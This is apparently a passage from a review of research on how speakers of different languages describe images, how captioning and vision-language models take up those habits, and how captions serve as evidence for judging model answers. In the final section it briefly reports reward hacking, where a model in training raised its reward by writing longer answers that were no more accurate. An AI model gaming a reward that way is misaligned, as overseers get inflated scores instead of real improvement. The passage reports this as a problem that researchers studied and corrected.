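Annotators worked in batches of 15 photographs. They first saw all 15 together with English captions and rated each caption on a scale from bad to excellent. A model trained on English captions had written these in the style of COCO. The annotators then saw the photographs again one at a time, without the captions, and described each in the target language. The researchers chose batches of 15 so that annotators would absorb the style of the English captions but forget the exact wording. For most languages, two annotators captioned every image independently.

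The written guidelines, also in English, told annotators to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend. They recommended starting with the most salient object or person, then identifying the main relation, the activity and the most salient attributes, adding the background, and combining these in one caption. An excellent caption covered the whole image, "including all the main objects, activities, and their relationships".

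These steps kept the style consistent across 36 languages, which is useful for comparing models but a drawback for studying cultural differences. The annotators had just graded 15 examples of what to mention, so their captions do not reflect only what they notice by default. The examples came from a model trained on English speakers' captions and probably passed on some of those speakers' habits. The guidelines may have had a similar effect. They put the focal object first, but they also asked everyone to include the background, even people who would otherwise have left it out.

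The choice and training of annotators could also have narrowed the differences. All annotators had to be proficient in English, and for some of the less widely used languages they were linguists with advanced knowledge of the language, not native speakers. The researchers ran pilots on 150 images, had annotators rate the resulting captions, and clarified the guidelines until very few low-quality captions remained. The first six languages needed four or five pilots each. If raters mistook an unfamiliar way of describing a scene for poor quality, this process would have taught annotators to avoid it.

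Thapliyal and colleagues cite captions of a photograph of racing cars in a museum as evidence that the annotators were not translating. One Spanish caption mentions the number 42 and one Thai caption mentions convertibles, and neither detail is in the English captions. The annotators clearly looked at the picture themselves, but they might have described it differently if they had not seen the English examples. The size of any difference is unknown because there was no comparison group that skipped the first screen.

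The captions of that photograph also show how easily someone could overstate differences between languages. One German annotator wrote a general line about racing cars of various colors at a car show, while the other identified a silver Porsche 718 on a low platform in the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart. Most images have only two captions per language, so one annotator's interest in cars can look like a pattern among German speakers.

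### Which things people mention in 31 languages

Berger and Ponti (2025), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, used Crossmodal-3600 to measure entity saliency, the share of an image's captions that mention a given kind of thing present in it. For language $l$, entity $o$ and image $i$, the formula is

$$\text{saliency}(l,o,i) = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l} f(o, c_j^{\,l}),$$

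where $n_l$ is the number of captions of the image in that language and $c_j^{\,l}$ is the $j$-th of them. The function $f$ equals 1 if the caption mentions the entity and 0 if it does not. A specific word also counts as a mention of every broader category it belongs to. In one photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so "dancer" and "person" each score 1. Of the three Dutch captions, one mentions dancers, another mentions people, and the third mentions only a costume and a performance. The Dutch scores are therefore 1/3 for "dancer" and 2/3 for "person".

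To apply the formula to a whole dataset, Berger and Ponti translated the captions into English, extracted the nouns and matched them to WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. When a word had several meanings, a language model chose the most likely one in context. They also went through all 3,600 images by hand and noted which of 25 broad categories each one contained. This let them discard mentions of things that were not in the picture, such as the camera in a caption about a woman with her back to the camera. In a check of 155 captions, 97% of the entities the method extracted were correct, and it found 97% of those a person had marked.

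Animals, food and people are prominent in every language, with average saliencies of 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66 in the images that contained them. Bags, timepieces and jewelry scored about 0.1 or less. Saliency varied most between languages for the sky, with a standard deviation of 0.109, followed by plants (0.069) and mountains (0.063). Captions in a language one standard deviation above the average for the sky mention a visible sky about 22 more times per 100 captions than those in a language one standard deviation below.

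These results broadly agree with the psychological experiments, in which people differed more consistently in how much they said about the surroundings than in whether they noticed the main object. The agreement is rough because a mountain can be the subject of a photograph and a person can be a small figure in the distance, and the saliency score does not distinguish between these cases.

Captions in languages from the same part of the world also tended to mention the same things, although the correlation between geographical distance and difference in saliency was modest, at 0.34. The correlation for genetic distance, meaning how distantly two languages are related, was 0.26. Similarity in the languages' sound systems had no detectable effect. An earlier paper, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017), compared Dutch,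 German and US English captions and found that the properties it examined, including the use of negation and the specificity of descriptions, were stable across the three languages. One would expect this if neighboring languages share many habits, and the result provides little evidence about more distant ones.

The choice of photograph strongly influenced how much people mentioned. In all 31 languages, captions of pictures from Japanese-speaking areas contained more entities on average than captions of pictures from English-speaking areas. Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda had likewise found more objects in Japanese street scenes. For most languages, whether the photograph came from home or abroad made little difference, but speakers of Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai mentioned noticeably more in pictures from their own regions. A developer who compares captions of different photographs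 in different languages could therefore conclude that one group of speakers is more observant when its photographs simply contain more objects.

The images are also less varied than their number suggests. Seventeen of the 100 Ukrainian photographs come from a single large protest.

### English and Japanese captions of the same photographs

Berger and Ponti took Crossmodal-3600 to have only two annotators per language, so they compared individual languages using COCO and STAIR Captions, which together have about five English and five Japanese captions for each photograph. Around 2,100 people contributed to STAIR, so no single person's habits could dominate the Japanese captions. Thapliyal and colleagues describe Crossmodal-3600 as having two annotators per image, from a pool whose size they do not report, but the pool could well have been small.

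For each category, they divided the average saliency in one language by the average in the other. These were the largest ratios in each direction:

| More salient in English | English/Japanese ratio | More salient in Japanese | Japanese/English ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
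| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments (not significant) | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

The pattern only partly fits a simple contrast between Western attention to objects and Japanese attention to context. Japanese captions mentioned mountains more often, as the contrast predicts, but English captions more often mentioned buildings, furniture and water, which also usually belong to the surroundings. The results from the underwater scenes would therefore wrongly predict that Japanese captions of living rooms mention furniture more often. Japanese captions also led on clothing and body parts, which are mostly details of people, who are often the focus of a picture.

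This does not refute the theory, because the theory also concerns relationships between things, which a count of nouns ignores. The categories also do not separate foreground from background, so a building counts the same whether it fills the frame or stands behind a family.

Some of the differences may come from the instructions. COCO's annotators had to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and write at least eight words. They could easily have considered a person's shirt unimportant. STAIR's annotators had to write a single sentence of more than 15 letters about what was happening and what was visible, with no instruction to leave out unimportant details. They also had to leave out emotions and opinions about the image. Annotators who read that rule broadly might have left out the feelings of people or animals, which Japanese participants had been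 more likely than Americans to see in the fish.

This objection weakens the clothing result less than the others. In Crossmodal-3600, where English and Japanese annotators had the same instructions, Berger and Ponti found an even larger Japanese/English ratio for clothing, 3.78, and a ratio of 3.52 for body parts. Crossmodal-3600 might reflect the habits of very few people, and the COCO comparison might reflect different instructions, but neither problem explains why clothing was more salient in Japanese both times. Among specific kinds of clothing, only shirts were significantly more salient in Japanese in both datasets, so the difference may have more to do with how people describe a man in a shirt than with a general interest in clothing.

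High ratios can also exaggerate how much two sets of captions differ. The categories with the largest ratios were among those that people everywhere mention least. If 5% of captions in one language and 10% in another mentioned a visible item of clothing, the ratio would be 2, but 90% of the captions in the second language would still omit it.

### How much another language adds

Saliency shows which things a language's speakers tend to mention. Another measure is how much more of a scene a group of captions covers when the captions come from different languages. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception*, measured this with scene graphs, which list the objects, attributes and relations that a caption states. They worked with English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and studied captions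 by people and by models.

In the researchers' own small experiment, an English speaker wrote about two very small boats on a river, and a Japanese speaker mentioned two boats on the water and a building behind them. The scene graph of the English caption contains a boat and a river as objects, "small" as an attribute of the boat, and "on" as the relation between them. When a program combines the graphs of the two captions, it merges the boats and may also merge the river with the water. It adds the building as a new object, so the combined graph has at least three objects. The researchers set their program to merge doubtful cases so that it would not count one thing twice under different names.

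For each image, Ye and colleagues started with a caption in one language and combined its graph with those of either two more captions in that language or two captions in other languages. With human captions from Crossmodal-3600, the average sizes were:

| | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions in one language | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Captions in several languages | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

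The multilingual sets had 46% more objects, 66% more relations and 67% more attributes. These percentages compare averages over many combinations of languages and do not describe any particular trio. All three trios with separate figures had fewer objects than the multilingual average. English, French and Chinese had 3.71, and the other two had 3.92 and 3.93. The average must therefore depend heavily on combinations that gained much more.

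The gain also depends on the baseline. The combined English, French and Chinese sets had 43% more objects than the English-only sets, but the English-only sets had the fewest of any single language, averaging 2.59 objects compared with 3.41 for the Japanese-only sets. The gain falls to 31% when the baseline is the average of the English-only, French-only and Chinese-only sets. Some of the apparent benefit of adding languages to English therefore comes from adding people who wrote more detailed captions.

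A more serious problem is that the two sides of the comparison may not have contained equal numbers of captions. Each set was supposed to have three, but Crossmodal-3600 has exactly two English captions and two Russian captions for every image, and never more than two in Japanese. Only 32 images have a third Chinese caption. It is therefore unclear what the third caption in the English-only sets was. If it was a repeat, or if those sets had only two captions, they drew on two people while the multilingual sets drew on three, and a third person would probably add something new in any language.

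Other results from the same project suggest that the real effect of language is smaller. For the machine-written captions, which did include three per language, the gain in objects was between 20% and 24%. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, the later version of the work, also reports a small experiment in which ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan captioned 30 photographs. Adding Japanese captions to English ones produced 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than adding further English captions.

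Comparing captions in pairs avoids the problem of the missing third caption. Ye and colleagues used a language model to turn each translated human caption into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and measured the distances between captions of the same image. The distances average 0.41 within a language and 0.44 between languages, a difference of about 8%. Two Chinese captions were typically further apart (0.45) than an English and a Japanese one (0.44). Both this measure and the count of objects suggest that a person's language adds modestly to the large differences between individuals, though the two measures are not interchangeable.

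Captions in different languages can differ modestly but systematically. One photograph in the small experiment shows luggage beside some tables. The three reproduced English captions describe the luggage and the tables, and one calls the luggage unattended. All three Japanese captions mention a man sitting or waiting there. In another example, every Japanese caption of a cat on a chair mentions the owl on the cushion next to it, and no English caption does. The researchers selected these examples and consider them representative, but the examples don't show how common the difference is.

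### Measuring everything in English

Both teams translated the captions into English before counting anything, because the tools for finding objects, attributes and relations in text work best or exist only in English. Using one language also prevents differences between the tools from appearing as differences between the speakers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues worked with captions in the original languages, but covered only three languages.

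Translation itself can add or remove content. A French speaker who checked some of the translations for Ye and colleagues objected that *toile d'araignée* (cobweb) had been translated as a spider and a spider web. A scene graph made from that translation would contain an animal that the caption did not mention. Berger and Ponti note the opposite risk, that something with no English name will be translated with a more general term. When a Japanese caption omits the subject, a translator may have to supply a person or an object that the describer never named.

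To check their translations, Ye and colleagues asked 15 native speakers to rate 30 captions each. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from 4.48 for Japanese and Korean to 4.95 for German, and the raters judged that the translations preserved about 98% of the important visual information. But the Korean translations preserved objects only 90% of the time, and a loss that large could hide or create a small difference between languages. According to *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, all the captions in this check were machine-written. Captions written by people may be harder to translate because they contain slang and unfinished phrases.

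The researchers also tested whether translated captions still carried traces of their original language. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the seven languages a caption came from 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. The researchers took this as evidence that quirks of translation did not explain their results. But it also limits what anyone can infer about a single caption, because the classifier should have done better if speakers of each language chose strongly distinctive content. Either the differences are too slight to identify one caption's language, or the vectors mostly reflect what is in the picture.

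The researchers also used a multilingual model to measure the original human captions without translating them. The greatest distance between captions in a set averaged 0.28 when the set was in one language and 0.34 when it was in several, so translation did not create the whole difference. However, this test again compared sets of three, so the shortage of captions could have inflated the result. Multilingual models can also place sentences further apart merely because they are in different languages.

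The need for reliable translation also affected which people the research covered. Berger and Ponti excluded Bengali, Cusco Quechua, Maori, Swahili and Telugu because native speakers had rated Google's translations from them poorly. Thapliyal and colleagues had added these same five languages to reach beyond those that dominate the web. The claim that animals and people are universally salient therefore rests on 31 languages, most of them European.

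Thapliyal and colleagues tested translation differently. They scored captioning models with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches reference captions written by people, and checked whether the scores agreed with human raters' preferences. The agreement was about as good when they replaced the native references with machine translations of the English ones. Translations from German, Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and Swahili also worked, sometimes slightly better than the native captions. At first sight, these results suggest that native captions are unnecessary.

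They suggest that this happened because the raters' guidelines put information ahead of fluency, and because CIDEr is not very sensitive to fluency. But captions that mention different things also carry different information, so one might still have expected the native references to do better. The raters and captioners came from similar pools, so both groups may have learned the same idea of a good caption. The models had also all learned from translated English captions. None had been trained to describe a scene as a Thai or Hungarian speaker would, so the test was unlikely to show whether native references give such descriptions higher scores.

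## How models take up the descriptive habits of their captions

A captioning model learns to imitate the captions in its training data. If speakers of different languages mention different things, models trained on their captions should too, even before any preference tuning. Ye and colleagues tested this in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*. They tuned eight copies of GIT, an existing captioning model. Seven each learned from captions in one language, and the eighth from an even mixture of all seven languages.

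Every copy was trained on the same 1,800 photographs from Crossmodal-3600 and tested on the other 1,800. GPT-4 had already translated all the captions into English, so every copy learned to write in English. Their output could still differ in what it mentioned and in traces of translation.

### One captioning model, seven languages

Ye and colleagues scored the copies with SPICE, which compares the scene graph of a generated caption with that of a reference caption. If the generated caption's graph has $g$ entries, the reference caption's has $r$, and $m$ of them match, the score is

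$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2m}{g+r}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of precision ($m/g$) and recall ($m/r$). Suppose the reference is "small boats on a river". Its graph has four entries: a boat, a river, the boat's small size and its position on the river. The caption "a boat beside a building" has three entries, and only the boat matches, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29. Scores are usually low because two accurate captions rarely state the same things.

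The main results use captions that Google's Vertex API, a commercial captioning service, wrote in the seven languages. Leaving out German and Russian, the scores were:

| Tuned on captions from | English test | French test | Chinese test | Japanese test | Korean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.271 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| French | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.239 | 0.253 |
| Chinese | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
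| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.266 | 0.245 |
| Korean | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.239 | 0.271 |
| All seven | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.252 |

On each of the seven languages, the highest-scoring copy was the one tuned on that language's captions. The English-tuned copy scored about 20% lower on Chinese captions than on English ones, and the Chinese-tuned copy scored 19% lower on English captions than on Chinese ones. If every graph had eight entries, the English-tuned copy would drop from about 2.2 matching entries to 1.7. That difference would be too small to notice in a single caption, but it could change how often a given kind of thing appears across thousands of captions.

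Some test captions may be easier to predict than others, so comparing different copies on the same test is safer. On Chinese captions, the Chinese-tuned copy led the English-tuned one by 0.029 but led the Korean-tuned one by only 0.005. With only one copy per language, a lead of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

These scores show that tuning can pass on a captioning service's habits, which may differ from people's. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the human captions in Crossmodal-3600. Six of the seven copies again had the highest scores on captions in their own languages, but the Chinese-tuned copy scored 0.124 on Chinese captions, behind the French-tuned copy (0.130) and the mixed one (0.131). The paper's summary nevertheless lists the Chinese-tuned copy as the best on Chinese captions.

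The English-tuned copy had by far the largest lead, scoring 0.254 on human English captions, while no other copy exceeded 0.182. Translation may explain part of this, because GPT-4 had translated all the captions except the English ones. Comparing the Japanese and Korean results is therefore fairer. On Japanese captions, the Japanese-tuned copy scored 0.154 and the Korean-tuned copy 0.134. The Korean-tuned copy did better on Korean captions, with 0.159 against 0.144. This is modest evidence that a model can learn the habits of a particular group of human captioners from only 1,800 photographs.

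A third run used captions written by LLaVA, but its published scores match the Google scores to three decimals in every cell the two tables share. This is almost certainly a misprint, so the LLaVA table adds no evidence.

### What LLaVA and Google's service wrote

Ye and colleagues also examined captions written by LLaVA, three per photograph in each of five languages. They left out Japanese and Korean because LLaVA's text in those languages was poor. LLaVA's image training had been in English, and its visual encoder produced the same features whatever the language of the prompt. Even so, sets of captions in several languages named more objects than sets in one language.

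The extra objects could have been hallucinations, so the researchers counted only objects that people had listed for the same image in Visual Genome, a densely annotated dataset. Google's English captions covered 1.55 listed objects per image, and a set in English, French and Chinese covered 1.92. LLaVA's English captions covered 2.86, and its three-language set covered 3.71. But LLaVA's French captions alone covered 3.55, so prompting it only in French would have produced about four-fifths of the gain.

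The human caption sets named the most objects in Japanese and the fewest in English, but Google's sets named the fewest in Japanese (3.13) and the second most in English (3.65), after Russian. A Japanese caption from this service is therefore not a reliable indication of how many objects a Japanese speaker would mention.

Google's Japanese captions also shared fewer objects with the output of two English captioning models than its English captions did (1.73 compared with 1.96). This difference is not good evidence of a different viewpoint, because the Japanese captions mentioned fewer objects overall. The shared objects made up about 55% of the Japanese total and 54% of the English total.

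### The language mix before image training

The language model inside LLaVA was trained on far more text than any caption dataset contains. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the languages in that text affect how well the finished model understands images. The study measured accuracy on three tasks, not what descriptions mention, so its results are indirect evidence about perceptual defaults.

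| Task | Western split | East Asian split |
|---|---|---|
| Naming household objects | Photographs from the US, Canada, the UK and seven other European countries | Photographs from China, Mongolia, South Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Thailand |
| Multiple-choice questions about images | Questions by English-speaking crowdworkers, plus material from Spain, France, Ireland and Norway | Material from China, Mongolia, South Korea and Japan |
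| Naming the emotion an artwork evokes | Labels from English speakers | Labels from Chinese speakers |

Western bias here means accuracy on the Western split divided by accuracy on the East Asian split, so a value of 1 means no bias. For objects and questions, Ananthram and colleagues also report a narrower comparison, between material from English-speaking sources and from China. There, one version of LLaVA-1.5 named 73% of the Western objects and 61% of the Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.19.

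Across six existing models with English prompts, the ratios ranged from 1.09 to 1.19 for objects, 1.01 to 1.51 for questions, and 0.96 to 1.21 for artworks. Prompting in Chinese reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

The ratios for questions are hard to interpret because the two splits came from different benchmarks. The narrower Western split came from one built on COCO photographs, and the Chinese split came from one whose annotators had looked for culturally relevant images. One set of questions may be harder than the other. LLaVA had also been trained on COCO photographs, which could have helped it with the Western set.

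To isolate the role of language, Ananthram and colleagues trained their own models following LLaVA's recipe. They joined the same visual encoder to one of two language models of equal size, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens. About 90% of the text for Llama 2 was English and 0.13% was Chinese, while Baichuan 2 had learned from a balanced mix. For the image training, the researchers used LLaVA's English data, a machine translation of it into Chinese, or half of each. The models trained on image data in one language had these ratios:

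| Task | Llama 2, English prompt | Llama 2, Chinese prompt | Baichuan 2, English prompt | Baichuan 2, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, narrower comparison | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| Questions, narrower comparison | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.17 |
| Artworks, all | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Artworks, positive for one group and negative for the other | 3.45 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

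The effect was clearest on artworks, where combining Baichuan 2 with a Chinese prompt removed most of the bias. Baichuan 2 also had a lower ratio than Llama 2 across all artworks when both received English prompts. That difference was small but statistically significant, and Chinese grammar in the output cannot explain it.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On the question task with Chinese prompts, Baichuan 2's advantage was barely significant in the narrower comparison (p = 0.044) and not significant across the wider regions. On the object task, switching Baichuan 2 to Chinese made the bias worse.

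A lower ratio can also be misleading. With Llama 2, changing from English to Chinese reduced accuracy on the English speakers' emotion labels from 29% to 23%, while accuracy on the Chinese speakers' labels stayed at about 13%. The ratio fell only because the model became worse at predicting the English speakers' labels. Baichuan 2 did become better at predicting the Chinese speakers' labels, with accuracy rising from 15% to 32%.

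The researchers seem to have prompted each of these models in the language of its own image data, so the table does not separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the data's language. Their results for models with bilingual image data do separate these effects. When they changed only the prompt from English to Chinese, the Baichuan 2 version's ratio on all artworks fell from 3.39 to 1.18.

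Ananthram and colleagues then examined the models' intermediate states with the logit lens, which converts each state into the words it most resembles. When the Llama 2 version answered in Chinese, these words were almost all English. In the Baichuan 2 version, they were a mixture of English and Chinese, with more English. A model can therefore produce fluent Chinese through processing that mostly resembles English.

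The researchers conclude that developers cannot remove Western bias in the final stages of building a model. Their experiment supports this only for translated captions. The Chinese image data were translated from the English data, so the model could not learn from them what a Chinese speaker would have chosen to mention. Native Chinese captions might have had a larger effect.

### Background first in Japanese

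In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025) collected English and Japanese descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs from several models. They had GPT-4o classify each description as holistic if it began with the background or analytic if it began with an object. After seeing three examples of each kind, GPT-4o classified 20% of its own English descriptions and 29% of its own Japanese ones as holistic.

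The gap depended on the examples in the classifier's instructions, shrinking from 9 percentage points to 4 when the researchers used five randomly chosen examples instead of six balanced ones. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, began with the background more often in Japanese under one set of examples and slightly less often under the other. VILA-JP, a model trained specifically on Japanese data, had a lower holistic share in Japanese than GPT-4o.

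Three native Japanese speakers checked descriptions of 200 photographs. They classified 18% of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions as holistic, while GPT-4o classified 29% of the same sample as holistic. The raters did not classify English descriptions, so their judgments can't confirm the difference between the languages.

The choice of photographs affected the holistic share of GPT-4o's descriptions more than the language did. On 1,000 photographs taken in Japan, that share rose to 58% in English and 73% in Japanese. The researchers had picked these photographs by hand to include a set proportion of scenes with prominent backgrounds, so the rise may have nothing to do with Japan.

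The strongest reason for doubt comes from an experiment in which Sabir and colleagues translated captions that people had written for COCO photographs:

| Captions | Classified as holistic |
|---|---|
| English originals | 12.3% |
| English originals, translated into Japanese | 27.5% |
| The same captions, translated back into English | 15.2% |
| Japanese captions | 27.5% |
| Japanese captions, translated into English | 16.3% |

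Translating the English captions into Japanese raised the holistic share to the same level as in the Japanese captions, although the content came from English speakers. Word order is the likely reason. In Japanese, a phrase that describes a noun comes before it, so "a motorcycle parked near a beach" becomes something like "a near-the-beach parked motorcycle", which mentions the same things but puts the beach first.

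Senzaki and colleagues had avoided this problem by ignoring word order when they scored opening sentences. A measure that depends on word order cannot separate Japanese grammar from Japanese habits of attention, so the difference in GPT-4o's descriptions is weak evidence that it has learned those habits.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, to describe complex scenes in English and in Chinese, 100 times for each combination of model and prompt language. English prompts produced descriptions with an average of 10.9 objects and Chinese prompts 10.1, the opposite of what the researchers expected from studies of people.

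The choice of model made a much larger difference, with 12.3 objects for ERNIE and 8.7 for GPT-4o. This fits the idea that a Chinese model attends more to context, but it could equally mean that ERNIE writes longer answers. The count also combined focal and background objects. In a separate text task, the models chose which two of three things belonged together. GPT-4o preferred pairs linked by a relationship, such as a seagull and the sky, more often than ERNIE did, although studies of people find that preference stronger in East Asia. Hu and colleagues tested only one model from each country, so they could not separate the effect of national origin from other differences between the models.

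Individual models have strong descriptive habits. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) compares captions of the same images by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and finds that the captions differ in level of detail, color terms and how they specify the viewpoint. All three models come from American companies, so differences like these need no cultural explanation.

Changing the prompt language may also have no cultural effect. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) studied the words for "this" and "that" in English and Chinese. Speakers of the two languages interpreted these words differently, but five language models showed no such difference and reasoned in an English-centered way in both languages. The test used only text, so it is not direct evidence about images.

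A comparison with Hindi gives a clearer view of whose habits English captioning models have learned. Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, took 10,000 photographs that English and Hindi speakers had described aloud. They also ran three English captioning models, including GIT, and kept only the words on which all three agreed. For 100 common keywords, they checked how often a word from one source also appeared in another:

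| Words from | Compared with | Share of those words also found in the comparison | Share of the comparison's words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | English speakers | 50% | 47% |
| Models | Hindi speakers | 26% | 40% |
| English speakers | Hindi speakers | 22% | 37% |

The models' words matched English speakers' words better than Hindi speakers' words. English speakers tended to name a sport such as baseball or golf, while Hindi speakers more often said "game" or mentioned the field or the players. Hindi speakers often named the tables and chairs where an English caption had "restaurant".

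Some of the gap may be due to the method. The keywords came from the English models' vocabulary, and software transcribed the Hindi speech before Pirlogeanu and colleagues matched it using a dictionary. But English speakers agreed with Hindi speakers even less than the models did, so poor captioning is unlikely to be the main cause.

More recent models instead tend to describe a cultural object as a typical example of its kind. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, describe 374 museum objects in English. An image generator turned each description into a picture, and another model guessed the object's culture. It recognized the recorded culture in 55% to 59% of the generated pictures, compared with 52% of the original photographs, but it identified the specific object in only 0.5% of the pictures, compared with 2.7%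 of the photographs.

The generator could have added typical features itself. Curators' descriptions of 230 of the objects went through the same process, which provides a check. For these objects, the recorded culture was recognized no more often from the curators' texts than from the photographs, but slightly more often from the descriptions by four of the five models. For two of those four, however, the gain across the full set of objects was within the range of chance. Every description was in English, so the study cannot show whether prompts in another language would have preserved more of the individual object.

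### Grammar, translation or habit

When a model prompted in Japanese begins with the beach rather than the motorcycle, its description may reflect Japanese grammar, training captions translated from English, or the habits of Japanese describers. Entity saliency and scene graphs both count what a description mentions regardless of where it appears, which removes most of the effect of word order. Another check is to translate the model's English descriptions into Japanese. If translation alone can produce a difference, that difference is not evidence of a Japanese viewpoint.

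Neither check can show whether a habit came from translated captions or native ones. To test this, a researcher could tune two copies of one model on the same photographs, one with native Japanese captions and the other with Japanese translations of English captions. Both copies would write Japanese, so a consistent difference in what they mentioned would have to come from the captions.

The data for this experiment already exist. STAIR Captions could supply the native captions and COCO-35L the translations, and Multi30K could serve for German. Yoshikawa and colleagues made a similar comparison but did not measure what the captions mentioned. Correcting the translations would not make them equivalent to native captions. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a benchmark in 14 languages, warns that native speakers who correct machine translations tend to preserve their structure.

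A comparison with an untuned model is less informative. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) reports that tuning Llama 3.2 Vision on new multilingual captions improved its scores on Crossmodal-3600 in almost every language tested. The tuned model may have learned what speakers of those languages mention, or its captions may only have become more fluent and detailed. A third model, tuned on the same amount of translated text, would help distinguish these explanations.

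Even a clear effect of native captions could come from the language rather than the culture of the people who wrote them. To separate the two, researchers would need captions in one language from several countries, such as English captions written by people in India and the United States for the same photographs, under the same instructions. If models tuned on the two sets mentioned different things, neither grammar nor translation could explain the difference.

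## Judging answers against a caption instead of the image

Captions affect a vision-language model again when developers use them to judge its answers. If the judge reads only text, its evidence lacks anything the captioner left out. Developers first used captions this way to catch factual errors, with a judge that also received the image.

### Captions as a check on facts

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF on 10,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and used helpfulness only to break ties.

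In early experiments, the reward model trained on these choices sometimes failed to detect hallucinations because it started from a model that matched text to images poorly. The model under training could raise its score by writing longer answers that were no more accurate. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without improving by human standards. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model written facts along with the image. For COCO photographs, these facts were the five human captions.

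Scores rose from 1.8 to 2.1 on their hallucination test and from 93.4 to 94.1 on a general test. The new version also penalized long answers and wrong answers to closed questions, so the captions may not explain the whole gain.

In this system, the reward model could still give credit for a true detail missing from all five captions, because its input included the image. The hallucination test used GPT-4 as the judge without the image, since the public version accepted only text at the time. GPT-4 was given a list of the kinds of object in the image and a thorough answer written by a person. It agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

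### How LLaVA-Hound made its preference data

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used a text judge to produce the preference data themselves. Their model, LLaVA-Hound, answers questions about videos. They made its preference data in five steps:

| Step | Done by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | GPT-4V | Ten frames from each video | 900,000 captions |
| Writing questions | ChatGPT | 80,000 of the captions | 240,000 questions with reference answers |
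| Answering | The video model | 20,000 of the questions, with their videos | Six answers to each question |
| Judging | ChatGPT | The question, reference answer, caption and model's answer | An explanation and a score from 1 to 5 |
| Pairing | A fixed rule | The scores | About 17,000 preference pairs |

For each question, the rule picked a random answer scoring 3 or more as the winner and a random answer scoring below 3 as the loser. It dropped questions whose six answers all scored 3 or more or all scored below 3. DPO training on the resulting pairs took about 420 steps.

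Zhang and colleagues report a cost of under $20 for these judgments, which looks too low. At the price they give, $20 pays for about 110 tokens per answer, fewer than the judge's instructions alone take up. Even several times $20 would be far below the $3,000 for LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons.

ChatGPT used GPT-4V's caption to write the question and the reference answer, and again as evidence when judging. The questions therefore cover only what the caption mentions. This makes the caption reasonable evidence for a narrow question, but the model is not trained on questions about anything the caption leaves out. If an answer brings up such a detail unprompted, the judge cannot confirm it from the caption.

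The captions also contained opinions, because GPT-4V was prompted for aesthetic assessments as well as object attributes, spatial relationships, changes over time and world knowledge. If GPT-4V called a beach serene, an answer that called it bleak would not match the evidence. GPT-4V's default judgments could therefore enter the data as if they were facts about the video.

### How the text judge compared with one that saw the frames

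To check the text judge, Zhang and colleagues took 600 videos, each with one answer that ChatGPT had preferred and one that it had not. They had GPT-4V score the answers using the video frames instead of the caption. A content filter removed some videos, leaving 490.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. If they disagreed equally often across the training data, a judge that saw the frames would have reversed up to about 5,000 of the 17,000 pairs. Agreement might be lower on ordinary pairs, because the test used answers that ChatGPT had already separated.

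It is unclear which judge was right when they disagreed. ChatGPT had a reference answer and GPT-4V did not, although GPT-4V's instructions were to compare the answer with one. GPT-4V had also written the captions. If it tended to overlook something in a video, it could do so both as captioner and as judge, and the two sets of scores would still agree. The comparison involved no human raters, so it shows how well ChatGPT reproduced GPT-4V's verdicts but gives little evidence of whether people would have agreed.

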